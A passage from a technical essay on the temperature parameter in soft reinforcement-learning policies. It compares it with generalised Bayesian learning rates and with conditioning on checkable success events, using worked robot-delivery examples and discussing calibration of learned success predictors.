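where c is a positive constant. While the estimates are inconsistent, the agent explores. As the residual goes to zero, the policy approaches one that always takes the best action, which an agent with a fixed temperature never quite does. Fellows and colleagues prove that a zero residual is sufficient for the estimated values to be the optimal ones. In their simulated control tasks, the resulting algorithms did about as well as soft actor-critic on simple problems and substantially better on complex ones.

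The residual is a property of the learner, but the multiplier c is not, and Fellows and colleagues call it "arbitrary". Because the residual is squared, rescaling the rewards while keeping c fixed changes how the agent behaves. Suppose c is 2, the typical residual is 1 and one action is worth 1 more than the other. Then α is 1 and the agent takes the better action with probability 0.731. If every reward is multiplied by 10, the gap becomes 10 and α becomes 100, so the probability drops to 0.525. A designer could avoid this by using the absolute residual instead of its square, but would still have to choose the multiplier. The choice of c matters less as learning proceeds, and not at all if the residual reaches zero.

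The residual measures whether the estimates agree with one another and with the rewards, not the probability that they are wrong. If the agent computes it only from states it has visited, the residual can be small while estimates for other states are badly off.

### A desired distribution over outcomes

Active inference, the theory of behaviour that grew out of Friston's work, appears to need no temperature because its agents' goals are already probabilities. Gottwald and Braun therefore distinguish its free energy from the one in the dice example. In active inference, the agent reduces its deviation from a given reference model, and the theory doesn't start from a trade-off between two goals.

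Someone has to specify how concentrated the desired distribution is, as Sennesh noted, and that sets the reward temperature. Suppose two thermostats are set to 20 degrees, one with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1 degree and the other with a standard deviation of 3. The penalty for a room at 23 degrees is 4.5 nats for the first thermostat and 0.5 for the second. Both rank every pair of room temperatures the same way, and switching between them is equivalent to changing α by a factor of 9.

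Observed frequencies can show that the agent is failing to get what it wants, but not that its probabilities are mistaken, so they can't settle which distribution is right. The first distribution implies that the room will be within a degree of 20 about 68% of the time. If it turns out to be that close only 30% of the time, a forecaster would revise the 68%, but the thermostat keeps its distribution and turns on the heating. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) describes preferences in the standard theory as a fixed prior over desired outcomes, which inference conditions on and does not update.

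A biologist could set the distribution from observed frequencies, such as how often animals of some species are healthy. If they are healthy on 95 days out of 100, health has an advantage over illness of log(95/5), or 2.94 nats. If better food raises this to 99 days, the advantage becomes 4.60 nats. The scale now has a factual basis, but it measures how common illness is, not how bad it is, so the animals would appear to prefer health more strongly because their diet improved.

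Active inference has a second open scale, called the precision. Its agents value information for its own sake as well as reward, and the precision sets how much reward a nat of information is worth. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the core theory does not specify it. They also show that no constant precision works well for an agent that always takes the action with the highest score when the reward function is fixed. After N visits to a state, the information left to gain there shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the possible error in the estimated value shrinks only as 1/√N. Between 100 and 10,000 visits, the information falls by a factor of 100 and the error by a factor of 10. The incentive to explore therefore fades too early, and the agent can permanently stop trying the best action.

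Their fix multiplies the square root of the information gain by the range of the value function and a logarithmic factor. The range is in units of reward, so this conversion from nats to reward is based on a fact about the problem. It determines how much reward the agent should give up to learn, but does not change the two thermostats.

### The same free number in statistics

Statisticians have a version of this problem in which the data are real. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. An analyst who doesn't trust any such model can use generalised Bayes instead. She picks a loss ℓ(θ;x), a score for how badly the parameter θ fits the data x, and updates a starting distribution π with

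q(θ|x) ∝ π(θ) exp(−η ℓ(θ;x))

Replacing parameters with actions, π with the default policy, and loss with negative reward turns this into the soft policy. The learning rate η becomes 1/α.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that the update is ordinary Bayesian conditioning exactly when

ℓ(θ;x) = −(1/η) log p(x|θ) + c(x)

for some likelihood p(x|θ) and some term c(x) that depends only on the data. It might seem that any loss could meet this condition, since one can always exponentiate it and call the result a likelihood. But a likelihood has to sum to one over all possible data, for every θ. McAlinn and Takanashi turn this into a test: add up exp(−ηℓ(θ;x)) over every possible x, and see whether the total is the same for all θ.

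Squared error, (x − θ)², passes the test at any η. The corresponding likelihood is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2η). An analyst who sets η to 0.5 claims that measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and one who sets it to 2 claims that the standard deviation is 0.5. Repeated measurements can show which value is closer.

One of McAlinn and Takanashi's examples fails because the total of exp(−loss) over all possible data differs between hypotheses. Let θ be the spread σ of a set of measurements y, and let the loss for each measurement be y²/(2σ²). This is the negative log of a normal likelihood, up to a constant, but without the log σ term. Without that term, the total is proportional to σ, and a larger σ always gives a lower loss, whatever the data are.

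The two probabilities of the optimality variable O sum to one at every α, but only because the modeller assigns the remaining probability to O=0. Conditioning on O is therefore formally a Bayesian update, but it lacks the repeated measurements that made the squared-error case informative.

When an update fails the test, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a decision posterior. A belief posterior states how probable something is given the evidence. A decision posterior is a randomised rule for choosing, which somebody selects because it scores well on a criterion such as

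expected loss + (1/η) × KL(q‖π)

Minimising this gives back the exponential formula, just as maximising reward minus α times the KL divergence gives the soft policy.

McAlinn and Takanashi also ask why anyone should use this criterion. They assume that the decision-maker trades expected loss against some penalty for leaving π, chosen from a broad family of divergences, and they require that unrelated problems stay unrelated. If someone is choosing a route and a lunch, and neither choice affects the loss from the other, the rule for choosing lunch should not depend on the rule for choosing the route. Within the family, only the KL divergence satisfies this requirement, up to a multiplying constant. That constant merges with the learning rate η, so the argument determines the exponential form but leaves η open. They conclude that η is part of specifying preferences, whereas in ordinary Bayes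 the likelihood fixes it. They add that the requirement is unreasonable when the problems share a constraint, such as a single battery that a robot uses for two jobs.

Strictly preferring a 73/27 mixture of a better and a worse option is unusual, because it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. McAlinn and Takanashi show that someone whose preferences among randomised rules obey those conditions never needs to randomise, and always takes an option that is uniquely best. The unusual preference still seems to me the most accurate description of a soft policy with a hand-picked temperature, in which the designer likes staying near the default and α measures how strongly. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend that analysts report η, how they selected it, and the units of the loss, which would be good practice in reinforcement learning too.

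### Calibrating the learning rate

Although η is formally a preference, statisticians can set it from data by requiring another property, usually that the spread of the posterior matches how uncertain the analyst should be.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, measure that uncertainty by reweighting the data. They give the observations random weights, find the θ with the lowest weighted loss, and repeat with new weights. If these values of θ vary a lot, the data leave θ uncertain. They then choose η so that, with a large sample, the generalised posterior contains as much information about θ as this bootstrap does. For a single parameter, η = J/I, where J is the average curvature of the loss and I is the variance of its slope across observations.

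With squared error, J is 2 and I is 4σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, so η is 1/(2σ²). A correct normal likelihood would give the same value, but this method doesn't assume that the errors are normal. If the analyst switches from metres to centimetres, the losses grow by a factor of 10,000 and η shrinks by the same factor.

With several parameters, matching becomes ambiguous. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for each way of weighting the parameters, and one of these is Lyddon and colleagues' rule. The formulas agree when there is one parameter or when the model is correct. Otherwise they can differ, and Onizuka favours one that never gives a higher η than Lyddon and colleagues' rule, to reduce the risk of overconfidence. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*,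 point out that a single number can match the whole pattern of uncertainty only in special cases. They instead stretch and shift samples from the computed posterior so that, with enough data, the stated uncertainty is the same for any η in a fixed range.

η can also be judged by prediction. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, set some data aside and judge each η by how well the posterior from the remaining data accounts for them. The separate data are necessary because, when the loss is never negative, exp(−η × loss) is largest at η = 0. Treating η as one more unknown and fitting it to the same data would therefore push it towards zero, where the posterior ignores the data. The paper also cites a result that predictions hardly depend on η when the training set is very large, in which case held-out data are little help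 in choosing it.

The bootstrap also applies to control when the agent has to estimate its rewards. Suppose it has tried two actions 20 times each, and one succeeded 12 times and the other 8. If we reweight these trials at random, the first action has the higher success rate about 91% of the time. A soft policy that chooses the first action with that probability has α of about 0.09, given the difference of 0.2 in success rates. With 120 and 80 successes out of 200 trials each, the first action has the higher rate in more than 99.99% of reweightings, and α falls to about 0.02. As in VIREL, the temperature depends on what the agent has yet to learn, but here there is no constant left to set. With three or more actions, a single α usually can't match all the probabilities, which is the same difficulty as in Tamano and Tomo.

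If the rewards are known, the bootstrap has nothing to reweight, so every repetition gives the same best action and the calibrated temperature is zero. The bootstrap justifies randomness that comes from ignorance of the rewards, but not the entropy bonus of an agent that already knows them.

Held-out data are harder to use for a policy's temperature, because a policy doesn't predict anything about the world. Choosing the α that best predicts a person's held-out decisions measures only that person, and comparing temperatures by the reward they earn doesn't test any probability. We could score a temperature the way Lee and colleagues score η only if the agent's probabilities were about something we could later check against a record, such as whether a parcel arrived on time.

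## Conditioning on an event that can be checked

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel to an office by noon and can go by the street or through the park. Its default policy takes each route half the time. Let the success event E be that the parcel arrives by noon. Someone at the office can record whether it did, so the event probability P(E|s,a) is a fact about the robot and the town that nobody has to define. Over many deliveries, the parcel arrives on time on 90% of street trips and 30% of park trips.

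### Bayes' rule leaves no multiplier to choose

Given that a parcel arrived on time, which way did the robot go? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

π+(a|s) = π0(a|s) P(E|s,a) / P(E|s)

where P(E|s) is the average of P(E|s,a) over the default policy. A robot that acts on these probabilities follows the success-conditioned policy, π+. Here P(E|s) is 0.6, so the street gets 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and the park gets 0.25, which are odds of 3 to 1.

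Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 trips under the default policy, 500 go by the street and 450 of those succeed, while 500 go through the park and 150 succeed. The street accounts for 450 of the 600 successes, or 75%.

The formula has the same shape as the one for the optimality variable, with P(E|s,a) where β(s,a) used to be. In logs it is

log π+(a|s) = log π0(a|s) + log P(E|s,a) − log P(E|s)

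In a single decision, a soft policy uses r/α where conditioning on the event uses log P(E|s,a). A designer could multiply log P(E|s,a) by k, which raises the event probability to the power k. With k = 2, the odds of taking the street become 9 to 1. But the street accounts for 75% of successful trips in the office's records, and only k = 1 reproduces that share.

The units used for the event probability also don't affect the policy. Writing 90 and 30 per cent instead of 0.9 and 0.3 leaves the odds at 3 to 1, whereas the earlier switch from dollars to cents changed the odds.

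Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies π+ because many training methods implicitly target it. These methods collect trajectories, keep the successful ones, and train a new policy to imitate their actions. Russo compares this with the many algorithms that weight actions by exp(βQ), and observes that conditioning on success involves "no tunable temperature parameter". Russo also distinguishes it from control as inference, which reweights all trajectories instead of dropping the failures.

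In a task with several steps, P(E|s,a) covers everything that happens after the action, with later actions drawn from the default policy. It satisfies

P(E|s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) P(E|s′)

so an action's event probability is the average of the event probabilities of the states it may lead to. No exponential or logarithm enters at any step.

### The temperature that would match

An ordinary soft policy can give the same odds as π+ in this example, so π+ may appear to have a temperature hidden inside it. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward of a route is its success probability. A soft policy then has odds of exp((0.9 − 0.3)/α), which equal 3, as under π+, when α = 0.6 / log 3 = 0.546.

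If the office is further away, so that the street succeeds 9% of the time and the park 3%, then of 1,000 trips, 45 succeed by the street and 15 through the park. Conditioning still gives odds of 3 to 1. To match them, the soft policy now needs α = 0.06 / log 3 = 0.0546, so no fixed temperature works for both offices. If the policy keeps the old value of 0.546, its odds fall to 1.12 to 1. If it uses 0.0546 for the nearer office, it takes the street with odds of 59,049 to 1.

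For two actions with success probabilities p and q, the matching temperature is

α = (p − q) / (log p − log q)

This quantity is the logarithmic mean of p and q, so it lies between them and shrinks by a factor of ten when both do.

| Success probabilities | Odds after conditioning | Success rate under the default | Matching α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 and 0.495 | 1.02 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.546 |
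| 0.09 and 0.03 | 3 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.0546 |
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 900 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.132 |

In the first three rows, the matching temperature is close to the success rate. Writing the formula for π+ with what Russo calls the relative advantage shows why. Let V be the success rate P(E|s), and let A be the amount by which an action's success probability exceeds V. Conditioning multiplies the action's probability by 1 + A/V. A soft policy multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(A/α), which is about 1 + A/α when A is small, so the two approximately agree when α = V. In the last row, A is not small, and the matching temperature is no longer close to the success rate.

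With more than two actions, a single temperature can fail even within one state. If a third route succeeds 10% of the time, conditioning gives the routes weights of 9, 3 and 1. Matching the ratio between the first two weights requires α = 0.546, but matching the ratio between the last two requires α = 0.182.

The matching temperature also changes during a task. Suppose the default policy succeeds 6% of the time from the start and 60% of the time once the robot is near the office. A soft policy with α = 0.546 would choose almost at random in the early steps, even though a good choice there can triple the chance of success. If the better action is three times as likely to lead to success at both points, conditioning favours it equally strongly at both.

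### What calibration has to supply

A robot has to work with predicted probabilities, which may be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), on robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, applies the usual standard: *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) requires that the robot succeed on 80% of the trials on which it reports 80% confidence. For π+ this standard is too strict in one respect and too lax in another. The policy comes out right exactly when the prediction q(s,a) satisfies

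q(s,a) = c(s) × P(E|s,a)

for every action the default policy might take, where c(s) may be any positive number that is the same for all actions in the state.

The table compares four predictors for the two routes. Its last two columns use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better in both columns. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) splits the Brier score into a calibration error and a remainder that depends on how well the predictions separate successes from failures.

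| Predictor | Street and park | Odds in the policy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 and 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Common factor | 0.45 and 0.15 | 3 to 1 | 0.113 | 0.263 |
| Power error | 0.81 and 0.09 | 9 to 1 | 0.026 | 0.176 |
| Pooled | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.240 |

The predictor with the common factor halves every probability. It has the worst Brier score of the four, but it gives exactly the right policy because the factor of one half cancels in Bayes' rule.

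The power error squares every probability. Since log p² is 2 log p, this has the same effect as halving the temperature, and the robot takes the street 90% of the time instead of 75%. The predictor with this error does much better on both scores than the one with the common factor, but it yields the wrong policy.

If predicted probabilities are off by a power, we can use recorded outcomes to correct them. Suppose we raise the predictions 0.81 and 0.09 to a power k. The 1,000 recorded trips are then about e¹⁰⁴ times as probable at k = 1/2 as at k = 1. Engineers recalibrate neural networks in a similar way. They multiply a network's log-odds by a number, sometimes add another, and choose the numbers that best fit recorded outcomes. So the data determine the scale here, which they could not do for the optimality variable.

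The pooled predictor gives every trip a 0.6 probability of success, and 60% of trips succeed, so it has no calibration error. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues point out that any model that always outputs the average success rate is "perfectly calibrated". But the pooled predictor's likelihood ratio between the routes is 1, so conditioning doesn't change the default policy.

Pooling is not necessarily a defect, since every predictor leaves out some information. Suppose that on dry days the street succeeds 90% of the time and the park 30%, and that on wet days, which are equally common, both succeed 50% of the time. A predictor that uses the weather gives the street odds of 3 to 1 over the park on dry days and 1 to 1 on wet days. One that does not use it gives success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, or odds of 1.75 to 1, every day. Both are calibrated, and each gives the correct posterior for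 a robot that has only that predictor's information. Calibration therefore fixes the scale relative to the information the predictor uses. Two designers with the same default policy and the same event can still build policies that differ in randomness if only one of them has a rain sensor.

### Counting outcomes

The most direct way to get event probabilities is to run the default policy and count successes. The counts identify the success probability for each action, the overall success rate, and the ratio between actions, but sampling error is large when successes are few. If each route has had 10 trips, with 9 and 3 successes, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 7.9. With 500 trips per route at the same success rates, it runs from 2.6 to 3.4. If the office is far away and 500 trips per route yield only 45 and 15 successes, the interval widens to between 1.7 and 5.3.

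A designer who wants only the policy can keep just the successful trips. Three quarters of them went by the street, so π+ takes the street with probability 0.75, whatever the overall success rate was. Dividing each route's share of the successes by its probability under the default policy also recovers the ratio of event probabilities, which is 3 here because 0.75/0.5 is three times 0.25/0.5. This requires knowing the default policy. If the robot had taken the street on three quarters of all its trips, the same successes would mean that the routes were equally good.

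In most tasks a robot never visits the same state twice, so a designer has to train a predictor that generalises from similar states. The predictor still learns from recorded outcomes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that, when success is a yes/no outcome, the best predictor under a version of the Brier score for partly finished attempts is the policy's value function, which is the probability of eventual success. Reinforcement learning already has methods for estimating value functions. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) relies on the same fact when it trains robots with the success probability as their reward. It shows that the probability at one moment equals the expected probability at the next, so a designer can train each prediction on the one that follows it, starting from recorded outcomes at the end. In the ideal case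 this recovers the true probability at every step, though in practice an error in a late prediction spreads to earlier ones.

The outcomes are necessary even if the robot was trained on perfect demonstrations, because a policy's own action probabilities may not show how likely it is to succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot that learned from experts who opened and closed an empty gripper at random. The robot is very unsure what to do with the gripper, but that has no bearing on whether it will succeed.

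Counts and trained predictors both estimate success probabilities under the policy that produced the data. If the robot later acts differently near the office, the success probabilities of its earlier choices change, and it needs new records to estimate them.

### Learning from examples of success

Often nobody has labelled any attempts, but a user can show what success looks like, for instance with photographs of a block at its target. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduce VICE in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* to learn event probabilities from such examples. They interpret rewards as log-probabilities of events, and let the designer choose whether the event should happen at every step, at one given step, or at least once. VICE trains a classifier to tell the user's examples from the states that the current policy visits, then trains the policy on the classifier's log-odds,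 and repeats.

Some of their events cannot be checked. In one set of experiments, they set the event probability by hand to exp(−distance to the target). This is the optimality variable under another name, and its scale depends on the unit of distance.

When the classifier learns from examples, what it identifies depends on where they came from. Let e mean that the task is done in the current state. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, work out the odds that a perfect classifier of this kind assigns to state s. With equal numbers of examples and comparison states, these are

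[P(e|s) / P(e)] × [pU(s) / q(s)]

where pU(s) is how often the user visited the state, q(s) is how often it occurs among the comparison states, and P(e) is the base rate, the share of the user's states in which the task was done.

If the user and the comparison data visit each state equally often, the second bracket is 1 and the classifier's odds equal P(e|s) divided by the base rate. Suppose two equally common states count as solved with probability 0.9 and 0.3. The base rate is 0.6 and the odds are 1.5 and 0.5. If the probabilities are instead 0.09 and 0.03, the base rate is 0.06 and the odds are the same. The designer cannot tell from the examples whether success is common or rare, but can tell that the first state is three times as likely to be solved as the second, which is enough for a single choice between them. The designer has to use the odds for this comparison. Treating the classifier's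 outputs, 0.6 and 0.333, as success probabilities would give a ratio of 1.8.

The missing base rate can make the robot prefer the worse action when the task allows several attempts. Suppose one action gives the robot a single try with an 18% chance of success, and another gives it two independent tries with a 10% chance each. The second action is slightly better, because its total chance of success is 19%. If every learned probability is five times too high, the single try appears to succeed 90% of the time and the two tries together only 75%. The order changes because multiplying the probability of each try by five does not multiply the total for two tries by five.

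An unknown pU is worse, because its effect varies between states. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine a user who completes a task by two strategies. Suppose 75 of the examples show the first strategy and 25 show the second. If the user tried both equally often, the first is three times as likely to succeed, but if the user tried the first nine times as often, the same examples imply that the second is three times as likely to succeed. They also describe a person who tidies objects onto shelves at eye level, while the robot's data come mostly from shelves near the floor. A robot that assumes equal visiting would infer that high shelves are more satisfactory. They note that earlier methods, including VICE, maximise the probability of success only under the unstated assumption of equal visiting.

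Their own method, recursive classification of examples, aims at the probability of future success. Its classifier C separates state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random, and weights the successful pairs by the overall probability of success. A perfect classifier then satisfies

C(s,a) / (1 − C(s,a)) = P(success in the future | s,a)

When the probability is 0.9, C is 0.474, and when it is 0.3, C is 0.231. In both cases, C/(1 − C) recovers the probability. "The future" here means a randomly chosen later moment, with nearer moments more likely. Nobody has labelled which pairs lead to success, so the method works backward. It trains C towards 1 on the success examples and towards 0 on ordinary transitions, but also gives each transition some credit based on C/(1 − C) at the next step.

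The objective that this algorithm minimises also omits the base rate, P(e), which multiplies the term for the success examples in the derivation. Every value of C/(1 − C) is therefore divided by the base rate. With a base rate of 0.06, an action with a 9% chance of success gets a value of 1.5, which is not a probability. The recursion only adds and averages these values, so the division applies equally to every action and would cancel in π+. As with VICE, the result still depends on how often the user visited each state. For when this is unknown, Eysenbach and colleagues offer a worst-case version in which the agent tries to reach many of the success examples, not just the easiest. This makes the goal more cautious but does not recover the missing probabilities.

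### How well calibrated the learned probabilities are

Eysenbach and colleagues report that their classifier's predictions "are not well calibrated", although the policies work well. The robots solved tasks such as hammering a nail, on which earlier methods made no progress. Those policies essentially take the action with the highest C, so C must rank the actions correctly, but its scale can be wrong. On a task that involved moving objects between bins, the predictions were too small, so they trained two classifiers and used the larger output instead of the smaller. Such errors would do more harm to a policy that samples actions in proportion to event probabilities.

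VICE's results are also better evidence that its learned signal is useful than that its probabilities are calibrated. When a robot arm had to push a block to a target at least once, Fu and colleagues measured a final distance of 0.11 with VICE, 0.17 with a reward for the true event, and 0.25 with a classifier trained once in advance. The learned signal did better than the true event because it also guides the arm when the block is still far from the target, where the true event gives no reward.

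Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, found that ordinary classifiers of this kind can assign arbitrarily small success probabilities to the states a policy visits. This would be disastrous for π+, since an action with a predicted probability near zero practically disappears. Their remedy is to add the state in question to the training data twice, once labelled a success and once a failure, and to refit the classifier each time. The prediction compares how well each refitted classifier accounts for its added label. They call the result calibrated, but it is not a success frequency. If every state has its own parameter, the prediction is

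(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

where G counts how often the state appears among the success examples and N counts how often the policy has visited it. A state that never appears among the examples gets 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98, even if neither visit count has anything to do with success. A state in which the task is always done, and which appears 10 times among the examples, gets 0.5 after 10 visits and 0.011 after 990. The number works well as a reward for exploring, and it let Li and colleagues' agents solve mazes in which VICE got stuck. Used in π+, it would favour unfamiliar states over successful ones.

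Later work on robots uses labelled outcomes again. *VLAConf* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations to score how typical a robot's current movements are, but this score is not a probability. To convert it into one, the method fits two numbers to the outcomes of a small set of completed attempts, which must include failures.

When a language-model agent becomes better calibrated, much of the improvement can come from scaling all its probabilities by the same factor, which cancels and leaves π+ unchanged. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to report its confidence at each step. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the training reward, which is closer to the agent's success rate of 0.057. The agent had mostly learned how rarely it succeeds. It also got somewhat better at telling good steps from bad. Among the 10%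 of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 0.493 to between 0.56 and 0.66.

Many evaluations of success detectors instead report a ranking score called ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. *TOPReward* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge 279 robot attempts and reports a ROC-AUC of 0.965 for its best version. Squaring every prediction would not change the ROC-AUC, so it cannot distinguish a policy with odds of 3 to 1 from one with odds of 9 to 1.

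Both kinds of score usually pool attempts from many states or tasks, whereas π+ depends on the ratio between actions in the same state. Suppose a robot succeeds on 95% of easy deliveries and 5% of hard ones. A predictor that assigns 95% to every easy delivery and 5% to every hard one is calibrated, and its ROC-AUC is 0.95 if easy and hard deliveries are equally common. On any given trip, it assigns the same probability to the street and the park, so conditioning on its predictions would not change the robot's choice of route.

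## Choices that remain after an event is adopted

Counting deliveries fixed the robot's odds at 3 to 1. But a designer who wants different odds can build another event, and anyone can also count how often that event occurs.

### A lottery for any temperature

Take two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. Give the agent a bell and a random number generator, and program the bell to ring after action a with probability

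P(bell|a) = exp((r(a) − max r)/α)

where max r is the larger reward and α is any positive number the designer likes. The better action always rings the bell. The worse one rings it 36.8% of the time at α=1, and about once in 22,000 tries at α=0.1.

Unlike the optimality variable O, the bell is a real event that anyone in the room can hear, and the logged frequency of rings will match the stated probabilities. If the agent takes each action 1,000 times at α=1, the better action produces 1,000 rings and the worse one about 368, so the better action accounts for 73.1% of the rings. At α=0.1, it accounts for 99.995%. These shares equal the soft policy's probabilities of choosing the better action at the same two temperatures. In a task with several steps, a single draw at the end, based on the total reward, does the same for whole trajectories.

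Fu and colleagues come close to this construction. They note that a designer can shift any bounded reward until its maximum is zero and then treat it as the log-probability of an event. They count this as a strength because it lets their framework express any reward function. But it also means that an event can be real and perfectly calibrated without fixing a scale.

The obvious reply is that nobody wants the bell to ring. The designer chose α first and calculated the bell's probabilities from it, whereas the office wanted its parcel by noon before anyone designed a robot. So the event should matter to someone for reasons unrelated to the reward design.

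This rules out the bell unless somebody pays for it to ring. Suppose the office pays the robot's operator ten dollars each time it rings. The operator then has a good reason to care about the bell, but the office picked α when it wrote the contract.

The office can at least check whether the contract leads the operator to choose what the office wants. An office that wants the highest expected reward is indifferent between a sure reward of −1 and a coin flip between 0 and −2. With a maximum reward of 0 and α=1, the sure reward rings the bell with probability 0.368 and the coin flip with probability 0.568, so an operator who wants rings will flip the coin. The office and the operator will rank all gambles alike only if the chance of winning rises linearly with the reward, because a chance of winning is a utility, and two utilities that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiplier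 and a constant. No exponential lottery meets this condition at any temperature. Linear lotteries do, but their zero point must still be chosen.

An event that matters in its own right can also have several versions. Suppose 60% of parcels sent by the street reach the office by 11:45, 90% by noon and 96% by 12:15, while the figures for the park are 6%, 30% and 80%. Conditioning on arrival by each deadline gives odds of 10 to 1, 3 to 1 and 1.2 to 1 in favor of the street. If a courier collects the office's post at noon, noon is the right deadline and the odds are 3 to 1. But if the office likes its parcels early, with no fixed cutoff, moving the deadline changes the odds much as changing α would. The reply works well for tasks that come with a definition of success, but less well when the designer has to write one.

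### Requiring more than one success

Suppose the office now needs two parcels, carried by two robots that take the same route, and the delivery counts only if both arrive by noon. If the trips succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is 0.81 by the street and 0.09 through the park, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the street.

Squared probabilities were an error in the previous section, because they contradicted the records of single deliveries. For pairs they are correct. Of 1,000 pairs, half by each route, 405 arrive complete by the street and 45 through the park, so the street accounts for 90% of the successes. In general, requiring n independent successes gives

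π(a) ∝ π0(a) P(E|a)ⁿ

A soft policy with log P(E|a) as its reward does the same at a temperature of 1/n. If the office needs only one of the parcels, adding robots has the opposite effect, because at least one parcel will probably arrive even through the park.

| Number of parcels | Probability of the street if all must arrive | Probability of the street if at least one must arrive |
|---|---|---|
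| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.603 |

Statisticians already use repeated events as a temperature when they search for the best design of an experiment. *Likelihood-free Simulation-based Optimal Design* (Hainy, Müller and Wagner, 2013) describes a method that Peter Müller published in 1999. The method samples designs together with simulated data, so that each design d is drawn with probability proportional to its expected utility U(d). When many designs are almost equally good, the sample is too flat to show which is best. The method therefore simulates J independent sets of data for each design and multiplies their utilities, which makes the probability of drawing d proportional to U(d) to the power J. Hainy and colleagues write that 1/J "might be regarded as annealing temperature". If J is too large, the search can get stuck on a design that is better than its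 neighbours but not the best overall, so a later version raises J gradually. J is a setting for the search here, and the experimenter doesn't need J experiments to succeed.

If the office really needs n parcels, then n is a fact about the office. But the odds become 3ⁿ to 1 only if two conditions hold. First, a single choice of route must cover all the parcels. If each robot picks its own route, conditioning on every parcel arriving still sends each robot down the street with probability 0.75. Second, the trips must succeed or fail independently. If trips fail only because a route is closed for the day, both robots get through or neither does, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

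What counts as one task may also be unclear. An office that sends ten parcels a day could count each delivery or each day as one task. If the robots choose one route for the whole day and only a perfect day counts, the odds are 59,049 to 1. Before building that policy, the designer should probably ask whether the office considers delivering nine parcels out of ten a failure.

### Every step, one step or any step

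Some events, such as a robot being at its target, can happen more than once in a task. Fu and colleagues separate the choice of event from the choice of when it should happen. They offer three "queries" for the timing: ALL requires the event at every step, AT requires it at one given step, and ANY requires it at least once.

Let p(s,a) be the probability that the event happens at the current step, and β(s,a) the probability that the agent satisfies the query from here on if its later actions follow the default policy. Write β′ for the average of β over the states that may come next. The recursions are then

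ALL: β(s,a) = p(s,a) × β′

AT: β(s,a) = β′ before the given step, and p(s,a) at that step

ANY: β(s,a) = p(s,a) + (1 − p(s,a)) × β′

After the last step, β′ is 1 for ALL and 0 for ANY. For each event, the policy multiplies each action's default probability by β(s,a) and normalises. Fu and colleagues write the recursions in logs. The ALL recursion then sums rewards of log p(s,a), as in the derivation from the optimality variable. The ANY recursion can't be written as a sum of rewards in this way, because the chance of at least one success is neither a sum nor a product of the chances at each step.

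Suppose a walking robot has to choose one of two gaits and use it for twenty steps. At each step, it keeps its footing with probability 0.9 in the first gait and 0.8 in the second, independently of the other steps.

| Query | First gait | Second gait | Odds | Probability of the first gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT the twentieth step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 to 1 | 0.529 |
| ALL twenty steps | 0.122 | 0.012 | 10.5 to 1 | 0.913 |
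| ANY of the twenty steps | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |

The per-step probabilities are the same in every row and all three events are real, but ALL is the right query here because a robot that falls on its third step has failed. Fu and colleagues recommend ALL for tasks like balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from crashing, AT for being in a particular place at the end, and ANY for reaching a goal at some point. They expect ANY to be the most widely useful.

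With ALL, the length of a step can act as a hidden temperature. Suppose each step takes a second and the robot is equally likely to slip at any moment. The first gait then keeps its footing for half a second with probability 0.949, and forty half-second steps give the same odds as twenty one-second steps, 10.5 to 1. But a designer might instead set the per-step probabilities with a formula, such as one based on the distance to a target. If she halves the step and keeps the formula, she multiplies forty factors instead of twenty, and odds of 10.5 to 1 become 111 to 1.

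Fu and colleagues compared ANY with ALL on two simulated tasks, using event probabilities that they set by hand from the distance to a target. In one task, a robot arm had to throw a block to a target. The average distance was about the same under both queries (0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL), but the block's closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. One would expect this, since ALL penalises every step away from the target, while ANY only requires the block to get close once. The evidence is weak, though, because there were five trials and both closest-approach figures have a spread of about 0.2.

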